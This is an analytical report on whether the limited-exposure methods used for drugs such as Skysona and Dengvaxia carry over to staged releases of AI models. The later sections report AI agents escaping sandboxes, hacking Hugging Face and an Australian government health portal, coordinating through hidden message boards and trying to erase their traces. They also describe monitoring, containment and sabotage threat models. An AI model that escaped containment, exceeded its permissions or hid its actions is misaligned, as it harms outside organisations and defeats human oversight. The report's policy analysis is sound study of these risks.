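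Skysona (elivaldogene autotemcel) treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the insulation of nerves in the brain. The disease mainly affects boys, and *Retroviral gene therapy in Germany with a view on previous experience* reports that, without treatment, it leads to death within ten years of diagnosis. Doctors collect stem cells from the boy's blood, and the manufacturer uses a disabled virus to add working copies of the gene he lacks. Doctors then clear his bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the altered cells.

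The virus inserts the gene at many places in the cells' DNA. If the inserted gene lands in or near a gene that controls growth, it can start a blood cancer. A boy receives the treatment only once, so he takes on all of its risk on the day of the infusion.

In an interim report on 17 boys treated with Skysona and followed for a median of 29.4 months, the investigators found no evidence that the inserted genes had disturbed other genes. The European Union licensed Skysona in July 2021. The next month its manufacturer, bluebird bio, announced the first case of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, and the FDA halted the trials.

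The FDA nevertheless gave Skysona accelerated approval in September 2022, when three of the 67 boys treated in trials had developed a blood cancer. It listed cancer as a serious risk and required the company to run a 15-year follow-up study. *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues, 2024) reported seven cases among the same 67 boys. By July 2025 the FDA (2025) had counted ten, raising the rate from 4 percent at approval to 15 percent.

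Most of this increase came from longer follow-up. Duncan and colleagues' seven patients were diagnosed 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. Only one was diagnosed within two years, the median follow-up at approval. One later case, outside this group, came ten years after treatment.

The cancer rate in the first trial also poorly predicted the rate in the second. Duncan and colleagues reported cancer in one of 32 boys in the first trial and six of 35 in the second, even though the first group had generally been followed for longer. If the risk were the same in both trials, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 7 percent of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. But the trials also used different chemotherapy to prepare patients and different drugs to release stem cells into the blood. Good results in an early group may not carry over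 if the treatment later changes.

The number of patients stayed small because the disease is rare and because only specialised centres can collect stem cells, give intensive chemotherapy and store the product in liquid nitrogen vapour. No regulator capped it. A group of 67 was enough to reveal the cancer risk because the harm turned out to be so common. If the treatment had caused cancer in one boy in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case in a group that size would have been only about 6 percent.

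In 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for an ordinary stem cell transplant, the main alternative. The change came too late for the boys in the trials, but it spares future patients with a matched donor the drug's risk of blood cancer. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025) also urges caution for boys with damage confined to one part of the brain's movement pathways, who usually have no symptoms until adulthood. Two of the ten such boys in the trials had developed a blood cancer, possibly years before the disease would have caused symptoms.

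Skysona is still on sale under these narrower terms. CGTLive, a trade publication, quotes an estimate that 81 percent of trial patients survived four years without major disability, blood cancer or referral for a donor transplant. For a boy with no matched donor, the treatment may well be better than any alternative.

Follow-up can also help the boys who have already been treated. Doctors are to check their blood counts at least every three months for at least 15 years, and to test every year for a single family of altered cells crowding out the rest. All ten boys with cancer had such a family of cells at diagnosis, so the yearly test may detect a problem before the cancer appears. By July 2025, nine of the ten had received donor transplants, and one had died from complications related to cancer treatment.

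But regular checks do not guarantee early warning. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* describes a child who received a different gene therapy for an inherited immune deficiency. Routine examinations found nothing wrong up to four and a half years after treatment, but the child developed leukaemia about two months later. A study that ended at four years would have counted the treatment as a success.

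### Dengvaxia

Four related viruses cause dengue, and a second infection with a different one tends to be more dangerous than the first. The vaccine Dengvaxia protects people who have already had dengue. In people who have never had it, the vaccine probably acts like a symptomless first infection, so their first real infection behaves like a second.

*Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes how the danger emerged. Over the first 25 months of two large trials, severe dengue was 93 percent less common among vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 than among those given a placebo. But among children aged 2 to 5, a larger share of the vaccinated group than of the placebo group had been hospitalized with dengue by the end of the third year. The difference was not statistically significant,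 and nobody could tell whether the problem was the children's age or that fewer of them had already had dengue.

Regulators licensed the dengue vaccine from 2015 for people aged nine and over. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it only where at least 70 percent of the target group had already been infected with dengue. In early 2016 the Philippines began a school vaccination programme for about a million children aged nine and ten in areas where dengue was common.

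In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine's risk depended on whether a person had been infected with dengue before. In the trials, children of all ages with no earlier infection were about 1.75 times as likely to be hospitalised with dengue over five years if they had been vaccinated. The Philippines suspended its vaccination programme, but by then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. Flasche and colleagues assume that about 15 percent of them, or roughly 125,000, had never been infected.

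Sanofi Pasteur made this discovery using blood it had already collected in its trials. It had taken samples before vaccination from only some participants, but every participant had given blood a month after their third dose. A new laboratory test could largely distinguish antibodies to a real infection from antibodies to the vaccine, so the company could infer who had been infected before vaccination. The vaccinated schoolchildren played no part in the discovery. The extra risk appeared in the trials only from about two years after the first dose, and the Philippine programme was less than two years old.

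### What a smaller programme would have changed

Suppose the Philippines had vaccinated only a tenth as many children and then held the programme at that size until the announcement. For a rough estimate, assume, as Flasche and colleagues do, that 85 percent of the children had already had dengue and that the relative risks from the trials apply however many doses a child received. Assume also that 1 percent of unvaccinated, never-infected children would be hospitalised with dengue within five years, which is the rounded figure for the trials' placebo group in *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of the US vaccine advisory committee.

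| Over five years | Actual programme | One tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated | 830,000 | 83,000 |
| Of these, never infected before | about 125,000 | about 12,500 |
| Hospital admissions the vaccine causes | about 550 | about 55 |
| Hospital admissions the vaccine prevents | about 9,700 | about 970 |

Flasche and colleagues avoided absolute numbers like these because hospitals in different places admit very different shares of their dengue patients. Their ratio of about 18 admissions prevented for each one caused is more reliable, but it depends on how common past infection was. If only 70 percent of the children had already had dengue, the same method would give about seven to one.

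On these figures, the smaller programme would have avoided about 500 admissions caused by the vaccine but allowed about 8,700 that the vaccine could have prevented. By this estimate, the large programme led to far fewer admissions overall, even though it exposed about 125,000 children to a danger that nobody had yet established.

The cap does better in this comparison if the other children could have had the vaccine later. WHO later recommended testing children first and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue. If the Philippines had done this for the excluded children after a two-year delay, and the benefit was spread evenly over the five years, the cap would have failed to prevent about 3,500 admissions instead of 8,700. That is still seven times the harm averted. The cap would then be the better choice only for someone who thinks that causing an admission is more than seven times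 as bad as failing to prevent one. Many people do think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it when vaccinating healthy children, though seven times is a high ratio.

The table also leaves out public trust. Flasche and colleagues report that the suspension damaged confidence in the dengue vaccine and increased anxiety about vaccines in general. Families and the media widely blamed Dengvaxia for deaths among vaccinated children, although most of the severe cases would have been failures of protection or cases that would have happened anyway. If parents refused other vaccines as a result, the total harm could easily exceed 550 hospital admissions. A smaller programme would have frightened fewer families directly, but the news might have damaged trust nearly as much.

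A smaller programme could have detected the harm itself only if it had taken blood samples before vaccination, since nobody could otherwise have told which children were at risk. Its 12,500 never-infected children would have had about 180 admissions over five years, instead of 125 without vaccination. With the samples, investigators could probably have detected that difference by comparing these children with a similar unvaccinated group. But few of the extra cases would have come within two and a half years, so the hold would have had to be longer than that.

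A very small group would not have been enough. *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children* describes a study of 2,996 children in the Philippine city of Cebu, 60 percent of whom received one dose. The investigators took blood from every child at the start and then about once a year for five years. Such close follow-up can show how antibodies and infections develop. But if 15 percent of the children had never had dengue, only about 270 children in that group received the vaccine, and the assumptions above imply about one extra hospital admission among them.

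### Small numbers or good follow-up?

No one has randomly assigned some drugs to a capped launch and others to an open one, so these cases cannot show how much a cap reduces harm on average. Because someone found a harm in each case, they also do not show how often a restricted launch misses one, or how often patients wait for a drug that turns out to be safe.

*Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 follow-up studies that Korean regulators required, none with a comparison group. Several reported no significant new safety information but, as with Japan's all-case surveillance, that may be due to the method as much as the drugs. Downing similarly told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that his own research could not show whether regulators were identifying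 the right number of problems.

The effect of small numbers is also hard to separate from the effect of good follow-up. The Skysona trials had both. Natalizumab after 2006 had good follow-up but no cap on patient numbers, and researchers learned a great deal while hundreds of people fell ill. The 28-day fialuridine study had small numbers but short follow-up, and its investigators did not recognise the harm. These cases suggest that follow-up is the main way to detect harms, while keeping numbers small limits how many people are harmed in the meantime.

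In all three cases the decisive evidence came from trial participants who had started well before most other users. The cases differed in how many people began using the product before that evidence was clear. Biogen Idec stopped supplying natalizumab when about 5,000 patients had received it outside trials. With Dengvaxia, the first sign of harm in young children appeared before the Philippine programme began, and 830,000 children received the vaccine before Sanofi Pasteur could explain it. A cap would have limited exposure during that period, but by the estimates above, many more children would also have fallen ill with dengue.

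## How are AI systems released in stages today?

AI companies have released models in stages since at least 2019, mostly to limit misuse. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

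This staged release came closer to adaptive licensing than most later releases have, because OpenAI spent the months between steps looking for signs of harm. But anyone could download and copy each version. OpenAI limited the public model's capabilities but not the number of people who used it, and it could not have taken back a version that turned out to be dangerous.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers. Customers sent requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and received the results. A company that supplies a model this way can admit users gradually, refuse certain requests, and cut off one customer or all of them. A regulator has similar control over a drug when pharmacies need authorisation for every supply.

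### Who got the 2026 models first

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tech Trenches cites his statement in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. From April, selected partners could use a version called Claude Mythos Preview.

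The first stage for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much shorter. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the model to approved customers from 26 June until 9 July.

OpenAI delayed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, internal tests suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyberattack capability. On 7 August the company paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI also paused Astra's training for just over two weeks before releasing the model to a limited set of users. That release began on 3 September, and OpenAI planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days.

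| Model | Who could use it first | How long the stage lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, from April | About two months | Anthropic stopped holding Mythos back in June |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers | 13 days | OpenAI lifted the restriction on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Days, as planned | Planned opening to paying ChatGPT users |
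| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety standards |
| New Anthropic frontier models | No general release | Open-ended from 30 November | Anthropic must first get better at detecting misuse |

Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber in November. Google still released models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news and commentary piece, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

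The stages in the table last from days to a few months, except for the two that had no end date. Developers set most of them because of misuse (especially in cyberattacks) or because their own security was not good enough. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour, since it did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised when tested internally. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception, because a government asked for the restriction. None of these cases shows any sign that someone estimated how late a harm might appear and set the length of the stage to match.

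A short stage can make sense when the concern is misuse. Attackers are likely to try a new model soon after they get it, and trusted partners can use a head start to fix weaknesses in their software. The developer also knows what kind of harm it is trying to prevent, much as the FDA does when it restricts a drug that causes birth defects.

But a short stage does little to catch a slow harm that nobody has thought of. Fialuridine would have looked safe after 13 days, as it did after 28. The first users also tend to be unusual, because a developer worried about misuse will start with the customers it trusts most. Their harmless use of the model is weak evidence of how the public will use it.

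### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's development and deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed computing environments called sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. The model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

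OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned (reliably does what its developers intend), so it depends more on containment. Frontier models train without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model is permitted to do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and another barrier cuts off the whole cluster of computers from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

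OpenAI has to remove much of this containment once employees start using the model for real work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees can give an internal model access to more of the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls built into the surrounding software, and live monitoring for problems such as leaked data or attempts to bypass security.

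Some models are easier to monitor than others. A monitor can catch cheating fairly easily when a model's written reasoning includes its intention to cheat, but otherwise the monitor has to infer that intention from the model's actions. OpenAI therefore tests how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before deployment.

OpenAI can also react quickly. In August it said its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its newer "control room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. By comparison, the median drug was withdrawn years after the first report of the reaction that led to its withdrawal.

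However, these figures apply only to misbehaviour that people or automated systems recognise, and stopping a model quickly does not prevent later harm from faulty code it has already written.

The reviews between stages assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These requirements are sensible, but they concern the strength of the evidence rather than how long anyone has observed the model, so a model with good test results could in principle pass quickly.

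Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

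When a developer pauses work because a model misbehaved, the length of the pause depends on the repairs needed. In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past a block on internet access. Training resumed after 11 days, IT之家 reports.

OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage, which is useful because harm can start there. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* discusses two incidents from July involving models the public could not use. In one, the models broke into another company's database. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Capping the number of customers would not have protected anyone in that case, because the models had no customers yet.

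### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Internal models can also affect later models. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. At OpenAI, the share of computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, according to an article in Transformer. The article describes how a model could quietly sabotage research by changing numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards unproductive work. If nobody noticed, the damage might not appear until a later model was in wide use.

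The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) called for laws that would include a speed limit on self-improvement, and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

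One of these steps is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei likens the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It is supposed to keep the cycle of models building models from speeding up out of control, and to give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one.

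This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the table. It is a hold period with a minimum length that applies even if all the tests go well, and it is partly meant to allow time for observation. But the essay describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). That suggests Anthropic chose a length it could easily manage, not one based on how long a hidden flaw might take to show. The wait also restricts only one use of the model and does not by itself delay release to customers.

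Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a self-improving Claude would need six more generations to become dangerously capable. Waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by 84 days. Amodei had written in his September essay that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

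Even 84 days is probably too high. While the newest model waits, Anthropic can continue the same research with the previous one, so each wait delays the research only by the extra work the new model would have done. That delay is most of the 14 days if the new model is much better at research, and close to zero if it is only slightly better.

It is also unclear who would know whether Anthropic had kept to the rule. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and which as capabilities work. The distinction can be hard to draw even in good faith, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Outsiders may be able to see more in future. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement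 with four firms*.

Anthropic also delayed the next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei said no security incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who has them run a copy. The company will extend the delay if the work is not satisfactory by January.

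Some coverage confused the delay in pretraining with the hold on new releases. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the article describes the delay in training. Holding a release limits how many people use a model that already exists, while delaying pretraining means that for six weeks there is no new model for anyone to use, including Anthropic's own staff. Delaying pretraining is closer to postponing the first human trial of a drug than to restricting its sale.

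Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that the company probably did move a date, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

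### Sixty to ninety days in law

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, in Diario TI, gives the fullest account of the proposal outside the essay.

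Across Häggström's six generations, waits of this length would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is in the range Amodei said would help. They would also noticeably constrain developers. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were only 48 days apart, so if both models had counted as large advances, the second would have come out before the company could use the first to help build anything new.

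Japan's time-limited licences for cell therapies lapse if nobody acts. But under Amodei's proposal, the wait ends unless the agency extends it, so a slow or uncertain agency would let the model go ahead. Drug regulators have been reluctant to remove products, so it seems safer to keep the restriction until the agency has approved the evidence.

Under other parts of the proposal, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability if safety had not improved to match. Diario TI notes that the essay does not specify these levels. It also reports that Amodei thinks compliance should be mandatory, as it is in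 aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required testing and audited risk reports but doubts they will bind a company that wants to get around them. He thinks it would be hard to specify a risk report that such a company could not game. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan depends on trusting the officials who would have the power to stop AI development, and that leading companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

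Amodei rejects a full pause. He argues in his essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. He considers even six weeks a substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's account of the essay. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by 90 days, four waits would use up a 12-month lead.

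Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the United States' short lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead, so they argue that it should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

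This dispute is partly about how long serious flaws take to appear. The 60 to 90 day waits in Amodei's proposal are a reasonable first attempt if developers can find most serious flaws within a few months of studying a new model. They would not reveal flaws that take years to find or that appear only in much more capable models. Nobody has good evidence on how long such flaws take to appear, so the case for 60 to 90 days rests largely on judgement and on what competing companies could tolerate.

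### When anyone can download the model

All these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Some companies publish them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. The developer then cannot limit the number of users, monitor what they do, or recall the copies.

In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its strongest models, set conditions for doing so. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that the conditions appear in a summary of DeepSeek's policy on managing systemic AI risk, and describes three levels.

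| Level | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against its safety red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; it also considers releasing in stages |
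| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Proof of a sufficient margin of safety, with an internal record of it |

DeepSeek applies the levels separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, so a model with an average overall score can still reach L3 in one area. Inc. Russia reports that if an L3 model lacks the required margin, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version, or limit particular abilities.

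Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models with their guardrails switched off. These tests are closer to what an outsider could do with the files, because the filters on a company's own service do not apply to a downloaded copy. DeepSeek has not withheld any model so far.

How strict the policy will be in practice is unclear. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on a Bulgarian news site. Even a short public policy is an improvement by the standards of leading Chinese AI companies. The article cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine of these companies (about 31 models) had published safety test results.

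A model's level depends on how it compares with its competitors. A model at L3 today could fall to L1 within a year or two if other companies published stronger ones, even if nobody had learned more about its long-term effects. This is defensible, because withholding a model averts little harm when people can already download a more capable one. But it means the least cautious publisher could largely determine what everyone else feels free to release.

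DeepSeek also approves access through its own service separately from publication of the weights. A hold period on an open-weight model has to start before the weights are public, and this separation would allow one. DeepSeek could, for example, run the model only on its own servers for a year and publish the weights only if no serious problem had appeared.

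## Which conditions that make limited exposure work for drugs hold for AI systems?

Limiting a drug's early use works because several things are usually true of drugs. A drug harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop giving it. One patient's reaction does not cause another's. The drug stays the same from year to year, the first patients are fairly similar to later ones, and a drug does not act differently because someone is testing it. Each of these conditions has exceptions in medicine, and most hold less reliably for AI systems.

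### Harm to outsiders

A drug taken by ten patients will usually harm at most ten people. Thalidomide was an exception, since it harmed the babies of women who took it. But such exceptions are uncommon enough that the number of patients is a good first estimate of how many people a drug could harm.

In 2026 AI models repeatedly broke into the systems of organisations that were not using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents (running copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for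 its messaging platform. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

The agent counts come from an outside investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service.

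Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

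Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta's Muse hacked one company. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so the problem also occurred outside the companies' own testing.

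The known damage was modest. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the damage wasn't small because of a limit on exposure. If the same agent had broken into a system with patient records, it could have exposed the data of millions of people who had never used an OpenAI product.

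It makes sense to limit what a model can reach as well as how many people use it. Similarly, laboratories that study dangerous germs control what can leave the building, because limiting the number of staff would not protect the public. After the July incident, OpenAI made its sandboxes more isolated and further restricted internet access.

This is a good reply, but limits on permissions and connections are harder to enforce than a cap on patients because a model, unlike a drug, can act to get around them. The agents in July gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. A limit on connections therefore needs its own testing. It can also make a model less useful, since an agent that researches public spending needs to visit public websites. For AI, then, the number of users is a poor guide to how many people could be harmed. Limits on permissions and connections restore some of the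 protection that a cap on patients gives, as long as the model cannot get around them.

### Ending exposure

Doctors can stop prescribing a drug, but they cannot always end a patient's exposure to it. Patients' cells built fialuridine into their DNA, and doctors cannot remove Skysona once they have infused it. A model on its developer's own servers is easier to withdraw than either drug, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once and users keep no copy of it.

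A developer has to recognise that something is wrong before it can switch a model off. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents on an internal system on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team's repair also wiped the agents' message board, and the team then restarted the evaluations. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

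OpenAI's newer control room can halt research quickly, but it would have made little difference to those 68 days because nobody saw a reason to use it until the end. The fialuridine investigators likewise chose to continue their trial shortly before the first patient went into liver failure.

Some effects also remain after a model is switched off. During the July attack, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Switching off the agents would not delete any copies other people had downloaded.

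Users may also object when a developer withdraws a model they like. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Regulators have met similar resistance when trying to withdraw drugs, though a company that runs its own service does not need a hearing before it withdraws a model.

Publishing a model's weights is a single decision that the developer cannot reverse, so it is more like infusing the gene therapy Skysona than selling tablets. The usual answer is to offer the model as a hosted service first. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experts on 27 safety measures, described staged deployment as requiring this step before a developer publishes the weights. Several of the experts thought staging would not apply to open models,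 or would be less useful if the weights were going to become public anyway.

Their doubt seems too strong if the hosted stage is long enough to reveal the harm, since the developer could then decide not to publish the weights. But the hosted stage shows how the model behaves with the company's filters, which people who download the weights can remove. Developers who notice a problem can end exposure to a hosted model more completely than doctors can end exposure to most drugs, but they cannot end exposure to a model once its weights are published.

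### A thousand copies of one model

The rule of three assumes that one person's outcome is independent of another's. Unlike patients, whose bodies differ, copies of a model all have the same weights. If a certain kind of request leads one copy to write faulty code, it will probably lead the others to do so too.

Statisticians meet the same problem in surveys that interview several people from each village, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. Suppose there are *n* observations, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

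σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The extra term is there because each observation partly repeats the other *n* − 1. Independent observations would give σ²/*n*, so the correlated ones are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Statisticians call the denominator of this fraction the design effect. For 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the copies provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

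| Correlation between copies | What 1,000 copies are worth | What 1,000,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

Adding copies soon stops helping, because the number of independent observations can never exceed 1/*r*. If 20 independent observations show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. (This is only a rough guide, since the formula is about averages and not rare events.)

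Nobody has measured a general value of *r* for AI models, and 0.05 is only an illustration. Even a correlation of that size has a large effect when failures are rare. If each copy fails one time in 1,000, then once one copy has failed, the chance that any other given copy also fails is about 5 percent, some 50 times higher than before. The value of *r* also depends on how similar the copies' tasks are, since two copies may fail together on the same task but almost independently on very different ones.

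The July incident illustrates both kinds of link. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Similar situations seem to have led to similar behaviour. The agents also influenced each other directly, by sharing discoveries and taking on each other's goals, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug does not cause the same reaction in another.

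In the extreme case, all the copies fail together or not at all. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that some event during a trial makes all 5,000 copies fail. The expected number of failures is five, the same as in a trial with 5,000 users of a drug that harms one in 1,000. But 999 out of 1,000 such trials of the AI system would show no failures.

However, shared flaws can be easier to investigate. When a man in the 28-day fialuridine study died after a gallbladder operation, the investigators could not repeat his treatment without the operation. A developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times, changing one detail each time. Any flaw the developer finds is likely to be present in every copy, and one update can then correct them all.

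Old records also help investigators find problems after the fact. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and KTVU reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Stored blood made similar checks possible for natalizumab and Dengvaxia, but few drug trials keep such complete records.

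This advantage depends on someone keeping records and investigating the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Three people, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, carried out METR's investigation of the July incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner reports that some models tried to delete or alter traces of what they had done, so the records are also at some risk.

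Copies of the same model are not independent cases, so a hundred copies doing different jobs can be more informative than a million doing the same job. The number of copies or users is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has been tested, and the variety of tasks and settings is a better one.

### A product that keeps changing

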